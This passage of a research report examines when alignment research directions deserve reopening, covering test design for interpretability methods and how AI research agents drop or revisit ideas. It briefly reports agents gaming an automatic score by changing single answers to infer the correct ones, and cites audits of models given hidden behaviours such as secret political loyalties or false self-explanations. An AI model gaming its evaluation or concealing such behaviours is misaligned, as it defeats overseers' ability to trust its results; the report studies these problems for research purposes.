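| A (θ = 2) | 88% | 73% | 12% |
| B (θ = 1) | 73% | 50% | 5% |
| C (θ = −2) | 12% | 5% | 0.2% |

If a lead tries each method five times on the target only, there is a 41 per cent chance that all 15 attempts fail, leaving no way to rank the methods. Five attempts each on the easy task would probably give method A four or five successes and method C none or one. Method A's failures on the target would then seem to be due to the task's difficulty, while method C would look like a poor method.

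To estimate the abilities and difficulties, researchers convert each success rate p into log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). In the example, the log-odds fall by 1 from the easy task to the medium one for every method, and method A's are 1 higher than method B's on every task. Real data follow such a pattern only roughly, so researchers look for the abilities and difficulties that fit best. A common extension also lets tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong methods from weak ones.

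*CWE-bench* (2026) applies the Rasch model to AI agents that tried 250 computer-security tasks four times each. On the task of median difficulty, the model predicts success rates of 77, 61 and 42 per cent for the top, middle and lower groups of agents. For 66 tasks, it predicts that even the strongest agent would succeed less than half the time. The model ranks the agents in the same order as their average scores, so its benefit is that it puts agents and tasks on one scale.

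The scale is only relative, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. *Position* (2025) stresses that ability in this theory is defined by the model and differs from a measured success rate. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) notes that a difficulty estimate may also reflect how strictly a task is scored, how familiar it is, or whether it is possible.

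A more serious limitation for alignment is that when every method tried so far has failed on a task, the data show only that the task is beyond those methods, not how hard it is. A crossed design can show that a method works on easier tasks, but the research lead still has to judge whether the target task is a harder version of those or a different problem.

Most existing data are not crossed either. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) studied 166 results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Each result comes from a language model working inside a scaffold, the program that gives it tools and instructions. Of the 111 models, 93 appeared in only one scaffold, so a good score from one of them could be due to the model or the scaffold.

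| Source of the differences in ability | All 166 results | The 35 results where models and scaffolds cross |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 81% |
| Scaffold | 38% | 14% |
| Particular pairing | 9% | 5% |

In the crossed results, the scaffold accounts for a much smaller share. With only ten models and ten scaffolds, though, the estimate is rough, and the share could be anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent.

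The pairing of model and scaffold can matter even when its average effect is small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53 per cent, in one company's scaffold, but GPT-4o scored only 26 per cent in it, compared with 38 to 39 per cent in two other scaffolds. An alignment method could likewise be good in general but unsuited to one problem, and a lead who dropped it after trying it on only that problem would be rejecting a good method.

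Published interpretability results rarely allow such comparisons. Barez and colleagues write that the field lacks widely accepted benchmarks and that researchers use different measures to judge different kinds of methods. A lead may therefore have to run the missing combinations of method and measure.

### Tests with known answers

A method is easier to judge when researchers already know the right answer, for example because they built it into the data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the designs missed more than 90 per cent of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent, although all four had looked equally good by the usual measure.

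When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered 3. This easier version of the problem shows that TopK can work under good conditions and that rare features cause it to fail. BatchTopK failed even on the easier version, which suggests a fault in the method.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on tasks of graded difficulty. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. These are the investigator's success rates for models that had not learned to explain their decisions.

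| What the investigator saw | One-fact rule | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% |
| Decisions and RelP | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% |
| Decisions and SAE features | 94.1% | 81.3% | 65.9% | 58.0% |
| Decisions and circuit tracing | 92.3% | 79.2% | 65.0% | 57.2% |

RelP, which Arora and colleagues used to estimate the influence of neurons, helped most on rules with two or three facts. A lead who tested only one-fact rules, where almost every tool worked, or only four-fact rules, where almost none worked well, would have seen little difference between the tools. SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit at any level of difficulty.

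The success rate also left out part of what RelP achieved on the hardest rules. Zhong and colleagues separately scored how well the investigator identified which facts mattered. With four facts, RelP scored 57 out of 100, compared with 34 for the decisions alone. The investigator often had the right facts but couldn't work out the exact rule. Partial scores like this help a lead tell whether a method is making progress on a hard task.

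### Baselines and random networks

A method's score means little until researchers compare it with a simpler method's. *Pando* included models that had learned to explain their decisions honestly. For these, RelP, which examines the model's internal activity, raised the investigator's success rate from 73.0 to 79.4 per cent, but asking the model to explain itself gave 81.8 per cent. When the models had learned to give false explanations, asking them did slightly worse than using the decisions alone, and RelP still helped. Interpretability is therefore worth the effort mainly when people can't trust what the model says.

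Another comparison checks whether a method finds things that aren't there. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many places in the brain without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and proposes also running interpretability analyses on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

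If N random networks are analysed and k of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) ÷ (N + 1)

A small p-value means that a random network would rarely do as well as the trained one. Even with only 20 random networks, p can fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, because it is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them matches the trained network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared BERT, an older language model, with 100 random networks. Simple classifiers reading the activations of any BERT layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but they did not do significantly better on any layer than on the random networks. When the classifiers had to identify parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers gave significantly better results than the random networks. Much of the information is already in the words, and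 random layers preserve it.

SAEs have a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs often scored about as well on random language models as on trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead used a trained language model and kept part of the SAE at or near random values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing what the model knows, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. Such scores would have given a research lead little idea whether SAEs were working, so neither the high scores nor their slow improvement were good reasons to continue.

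Beating a random network is still a weak test, because several explanations may fit a trained network. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either contains a 1. Removing only A or only B doesn't change the output, so each seems to explain the behaviour on its own. To find out that both matter, researchers have to set A to 1 when the input is 0, see the output change, and then do the same with B. This is another identification problem, and solving it takes a different experiment because repeating the removals would give the same results.

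### What passing a small test leaves open

A method can do well on a small model and fail on a larger one. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding the circuit that a language model uses for a task, such as completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The comparison used several ordinary models and a small one trained to contain a known circuit.

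Two of the methods were EAP-IG, which estimates how the model's output would change if a connection carried a different signal, and information flow routes, which searches for parts whose output resembles what a later part receives.

| Method | Small model with a known circuit (higher is better) | Llama 3.1 8B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.83 |
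| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.74 |

The methods tied on the small model, and both clearly beat random choice. On Llama, EAP-IG was nearly perfect and information flow routes did worse than random choice. Nobody knows Llama's true circuit, so the columns use different measures, and part of the contrast may come from the scoring. Information flow routes did much better on arithmetic in the same Llama model, scoring 0.22, so the failure was specific to the combination of method, task and model.

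The way researchers plant an answer also affects whether a tool finds it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used several training methods and adjusted them so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. One tool, which answers questions in words about a model's activations, identified the quirk 41 per cent of the time on average, but only 16 per cent of the time in new models that learned the same quirks by imitating the first models' outputs. Which training methods made a quirk easier to identify often depended on the quirk, the tool and the underlying model.

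*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence in 56 models with more worrying hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties. Models that had learned the behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples. A tool that finds a planted behaviour may therefore be detecting traces of how researchers planted it, and a behaviour that arises on its own in a leading model may leave no such traces.

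Failing a small test is often more informative than passing one. Zhong and colleagues argue that their task is easier than real auditing, so tools that don't help with it are unlikely to solve the harder problem. The exception is a method that needs a capable model, such as debate between AI systems, which could not have worked on models too weak to argue.

### How much a direct test is worth

In the running example from Wu's model, the failure of a second approach raised the probability that the first was valid from 0.41 to 0.43. Suppose the lead now runs a cheap test that a valid method passes 80 per cent of the time and a flawed one 20 per cent. These figures are illustrative. After a pass, the probability that the method is valid is

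0.43 × 0.8 ÷ (0.43 × 0.8 + 0.57 × 0.2) = 0.75

After a failure, it is 0.16. The test multiplies or divides the odds by four, while the other approach's failure multiplied them by about 1.1.

The same probabilities also limit how much time the test is worth. Suppose that reopening a flawed direction wastes ten person-months, and that reopening a valid one brings a net benefit worth ten. If the direction has a 0.43 probability of being valid, the lead should leave it closed, because reopening it has an expected loss of 1.4 person-months. If the lead tests first and reopens only after a pass, the expected gain is 10 × (0.344 − 0.114) = 2.3 person-months, before subtracting the time spent on the test. The test is therefore worth running if it takes one person two weeks, but not if it takes them three months.

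*Pando* suggests that the test has to have the right difficulty. Three invented tests show how much this matters when the initial probability is 0.43.

| Test | Valid methods that pass | Flawed methods that pass | Probability of validity after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 97% | 94% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Suitable | 80% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Too hard | 5% | 1% | 0.79 | 0.42 |

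The lead learns about as little from a pass on the easy test as from another approach's failure. Passing the hard test would be informative, but that happens less than 3 per cent of the time, so the lead will almost always learn next to nothing.

A test on an easier version of the problem also tends to make methods that work only at a small scale look better than they are. Suppose half of the flawed methods work on the easy version and pass as often as valid ones, so that flawed methods pass 50 per cent of the time overall. A pass then raises the probability that a method is valid only to 0.55, while a failure still lowers it to 0.23.

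Repeating the test until something works weakens it further. If the lead tries five independent variations and counts any pass, a flawed method has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once. The probability that the method is sound after a pass is then only 0.53, instead of 0.75. The analysis of the dead salmon went wrong in the same way. The lead can avoid this by deciding beforehand which result will count.

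### Questions to answer before reopening a direction

The first five questions help to decide whether to reopen a direction at all.

| Question | Answers in favour of reopening | Answers against |
|---|---|---|
| How much effort has it already had? | Less than its rivals | So much that it would probably have worked even on a hard problem |
| Why did people stop? | Funding ended, people left, or the test was a poor one | Someone found a flaw that is still there |
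| What has changed since? | New tools, models or evidence remove a known obstacle | Only that other directions have failed too |
| What would it cost to reopen? | Little, because the code, data and records of failed experiments survive | Nearly as much as a new direction |
| What is the cheapest decisive test? | A small task that a flawed version would probably fail | Only a full-scale attempt would be informative |

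Failures elsewhere are only a weak reason on their own. For neurons, the answer to the third question was much stronger, because Arora and colleagues had found that earlier comparisons measured the wrong quantities. If nobody recorded why people stopped, asking a few of them may be the easiest test.

The lead must also decide when to stop again. Suppose a direction has passed the suitable test, so it is valid with probability 0.75, and a valid direction has a 20 per cent chance of a breakthrough each month. After six months without one, the probability that the direction is valid falls to 0.44, about where it was before the test. If the problem is hard and the monthly chance is only 5 per cent, the same decline takes about 26 months. The right time limit therefore depends on the problem's difficulty, which the lead doesn't know. A time limit works better when combined with an intermediate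 result that a valid method should reach early even on a hard problem, such as identifying the right facts before finding the exact rule.

The lead should write down the limit and the result before work starts, because a team that has spent six months on a direction will find reasons to continue. A strict limit doesn't rule out another return. Wu's searcher can work out the whole sequence of thresholds at the outset, since all it learns before a breakthrough is that one hasn't happened yet. A lead can likewise decide in advance to stop after six months and to reconsider the direction once two rival directions have received the same effort and failed.

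## What changes when AI agents do the research?

AI agents can make returning to a dropped approach more worthwhile if they save more effort on old projects than on new ideas, and less worthwhile if they save more on new ideas. In published tests, agents drop ideas quickly and rarely go back to them unless someone tells them to.

### How much research agents do

Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. The share had been below 1 per cent in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude models judge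 how much of the work Claude did, so the figure depends on the company's own product rating itself. Even so, the ratings did not put any of the work at the highest level, where Claude would need no people.

### Cheaper ideas, faster work and cheaper returns

Agents affect the choice between old and new approaches by making new ones cheaper to develop, speeding up work on all approaches, and making old projects easier to reopen. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. The $4 covers the language model but not the computers that run the experiments.

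When the difficulty is known, Wu's searcher should spend less time on each approach if ideas become easier to produce or work gets faster. But a team with agents also gets more done in that time. To show whether an old project deserves more work, the table below therefore counts work instead of time. One unit of work is what a team without agents does in one unit of time. The table applies invented tenfold improvements to Wu's main example.

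| What agents change | Work per approach, if the problem is known to be easy | Work on approach 1 before the first drop, if the difficulty is unknown | Work added on the first return, if the difficulty is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.79 | 1.05 | 0.08 |
| New approaches are ten times cheaper | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Work is ten times faster | 1.33 | 1.73 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

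If AI agents only make the work faster, a team should do more work on each approach, up to 1.33 units, which now take only 0.13 units of time. Extra work delays a fast team less, so it should get more out of an approach before paying for another. A team that dropped an approach after 0.79 units should therefore go back and add another 0.54. Better tools justify this return even if the team knows that the problem is easy. If new approaches also become ten times cheaper, the team should stop work on each one at 0.55 units. It has already done more than that on the old approach, so it should not return to it.

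The difficulty argument also weakens when new approaches require fewer resources. Wu's searcher returns to an old approach partly to delay spending resources on a new one, so when new approaches require a tenth as much, the first return almost disappears.

Agents may make it much easier for real teams to reopen abandoned projects. Wu's model can't show the effect of this, because it includes no penalty for returning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test that gives an AI system the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had largely solved the test 15 months later. This suggests that agents could help reopen well-documented projects, but the test doesn't cover projects whose code and data are gone.

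The net effect of AI agents on the case for returning to abandoned directions is unsettled, because nobody seems to have measured how much they have reduced the time and money that each part of alignment research takes. Yang and Cao (2026) argue in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* that when language models can produce ideas in abundance, checking them becomes the scarce resource. If people have to do the checking, a new idea that an agent wrote in a minute may still take a lot of work to pursue.

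### What agents do when an idea fails

A research team also has to consider whether agents would return to an abandoned direction when they should. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two papers that were not yet public, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when the data given to a prediction model have changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of language-model use. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both.

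The agent working on changed data rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Its tests were too small to support that conclusion. Suppose each approach independently had a 50 per cent chance of being valid, and a small test would reveal a valid one only 30 per cent of the time. After failing the test, each approach would still have a 41 per cent chance of being valid, and there would be a 96 per cent chance that at least one of the six was valid.

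Both agents could send drafts to an automatic reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither restarted its project, although both had the tools to do so and finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

The agents had to write a paper and had no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. The study also covered only two research questions, and the original authors knew that AI had written the papers. However, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same failures.

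*TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counted returns to earlier approaches in competitions to build prediction models by comparing successive versions of each competitor's code. A version counted as a return if it was more like an earlier version than like the one just before it, with something different in between. The best human competitors returned in 9 per cent of eligible versions, and 78 per cent of those returns ended with a better score than the version they went back to. OpenAI's coding agent Codex returned once in all its runs, and MLEvolve, an agent that keeps several lines of work open at once, never returned.

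The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, which used a small language model and had 12 hours, while people could work for weeks. The 78 per cent figure also doesn't show that returning was the best choice, because the competitors might have improved as much by continuing with what they had. But Codex recovered from drops in its score more often than the best people did, by adjusting its current approach, so an inability to recover doesn't fully explain its failure to return to earlier approaches.

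Agents in other fields have similar trouble. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested agents on open scientific problems, and in 34 of 64 submissions the agents recognised a shortfall but did not fix it.

### How people get agents to go back

A person or a second agent can partly correct an agent's tendency to give up on research directions too early. *SailSearch* (Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues, 2026) describes two IBM projects in which one agent ran experiments, another suggested directions, and a human researcher passed messages between them. When a few small experiments failed, the agent running them tended to recommend giving up on a whole family of approaches. The researcher challenged this, and later the second agent did too, asking the first to distinguish the versions it had tested from the larger family.

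One of the projects aimed to generate puzzles with a known best answer that standard solvers fail to find. The first agent built a generator based on error-correcting codes, then moved on to other designs, leaving the code and measurements in the shared records. When the researcher later asked which generator had the strongest evidence behind it, the agent returned to this one and developed it into the final version. General-purpose solvers then did not find the best answer in any of their 154 eight-hour runs.

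This return came from comparing old results again, and it would have made sense however hard the problem was. Verma and colleagues caution that their account covers one researcher's projects and can't show what the agents would have done without help.

These habits may not last. *DeepRewind* (2026) added software that lets agents undo conclusions when new evidence contradicts them, which reduced premature conclusions in literature research by 59 per cent. Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

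### Rules for dividing effort

Developers can also take the decision away from the agent and give it to a fixed rule. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, built a system that keeps its research plans in a tree. One agent writes plans and revises them after seeing results, and another carries them out. The system chooses among branches at random, with probabilities proportional to

(average score of the branch)^α, where α = 1 ÷ (share of the budget left), up to a maximum of 10

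If two branches have average scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the system is twice as likely to choose the better branch when the whole budget is left, four times as likely when half is left, and 32 times as likely when a fifth is left. It therefore explores widely at first and concentrates on the best branches as the budget runs out.

On 12 tasks in which agents tried to rediscover published findings about AI, the new system scored 0.774 on average. AutoResearch, which always builds on its current version, scored 0.702 with the same budget for language-model use. The new system also needed fewer attempts per task, 13.3 compared with 27 for AutoResearch. One task accounts for much of the difference in scores, and without it the averages are 0.753 and 0.727.

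Yu and colleagues tested how much the rule itself mattered by changing only how the system chose plans.

| Rule for choosing the next plan | Average score on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Concentrate on the best branches as the budget runs out | 0.598 |
| Always take the best branch | 0.563 |
| Favour good branches, with a bonus for those tried less often | 0.551 |
| Choose at random | 0.546 |

An adaptive rule that shifted effort towards whichever lines of work were still improving did best overall. The ranking is uncertain because each score comes from a single run per task, and random choice had the highest score on two of the eight tasks. The adaptive rule also did better in a repeat with a smaller model and several runs per task, scoring 0.537 against 0.507 for the best fixed rule. Yang and Cao compared four other search methods on 12 optimisation tasks and found that none was consistently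 the most efficient.

These rules concentrate effort on what is going well, whereas Wu's searcher, who gets no scores along the way, spreads effort evenly. Yu and colleagues' system also permanently excludes any plan that scores more than 0.05 below the branch it came from. This saves effort when early scores are reliable, but it would discard a good alignment idea that starts badly.

### Could agents retry dropped alignment directions?

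No lab seems to have published an attempt to have AI agents work through abandoned alignment directions. The closest case is Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on a problem that Burns and colleagues had studied in 2023. The problem is how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues don't describe their work as a return to an abandoned direction.

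The measure of success was how much of the performance gap between the weak and strong models a method recovered. For example, if the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong one would reach 80 per cent with correct training labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75 per cent recovers 0.75 of the gap. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

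Some of the agents' successes came in directions Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. This suggests experts' low expectations are a weak reason to leave a direction alone when agents can test it at little expense. But the agents did better partly because they worked more, putting in 800 hours in total. One of their best methods also produced no clear improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model than those in the experiment.

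Agents may not explore unfashionable directions unless told to. Chen and colleagues had agents develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents mostly copied whatever approach dominated the literature, and 98 per cent of their methods against flattery were of one type. Starting agents from human researchers' ideas did not improve results on average, but it did no clear harm either. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents that were each given a different starting direction did better than agents that chose their own. A laboratory could therefore assign abandoned directions to agents without expecting to lose much.

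Because agents tend to converge on the same type of method, a long list of their failures is also weak evidence that alignment is hard. If a hundred methods of the same type fail, agents have ruled out little more than one approach. The evidence is weaker still when each method gets little training, and in the main experiments by Chen and colleagues each got only about 30 minutes.

Checking successes is harder. Even with an automatic score, agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment found ways to cheat. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out which answers were correct. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, and warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge, the problem ARC worked on.

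Suppose a laboratory has agents retry 200 abandoned research directions, of which 10 are valid, and its test passes 80 per cent of the valid ones. If the test also passes 10 per cent of the flawed ones, the laboratory gets 8 real successes and 19 false ones. If a stricter test passes only 1 per cent of the flawed ones, it gets about 2 false successes. Cheap agents make it possible to retry all 200 directions, but people still have to find out which successes are real. The best candidates are therefore abandoned directions that researchers can test against known answers.

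Retrying abandoned directions with agents could be useful even if most of the directions fail again. Wen and colleagues point out that their agents record every dead end by default, whereas researchers usually publish only what worked. A later team could use these records to see exactly what the agents tried and whether a direction failed after half an hour or after a month.
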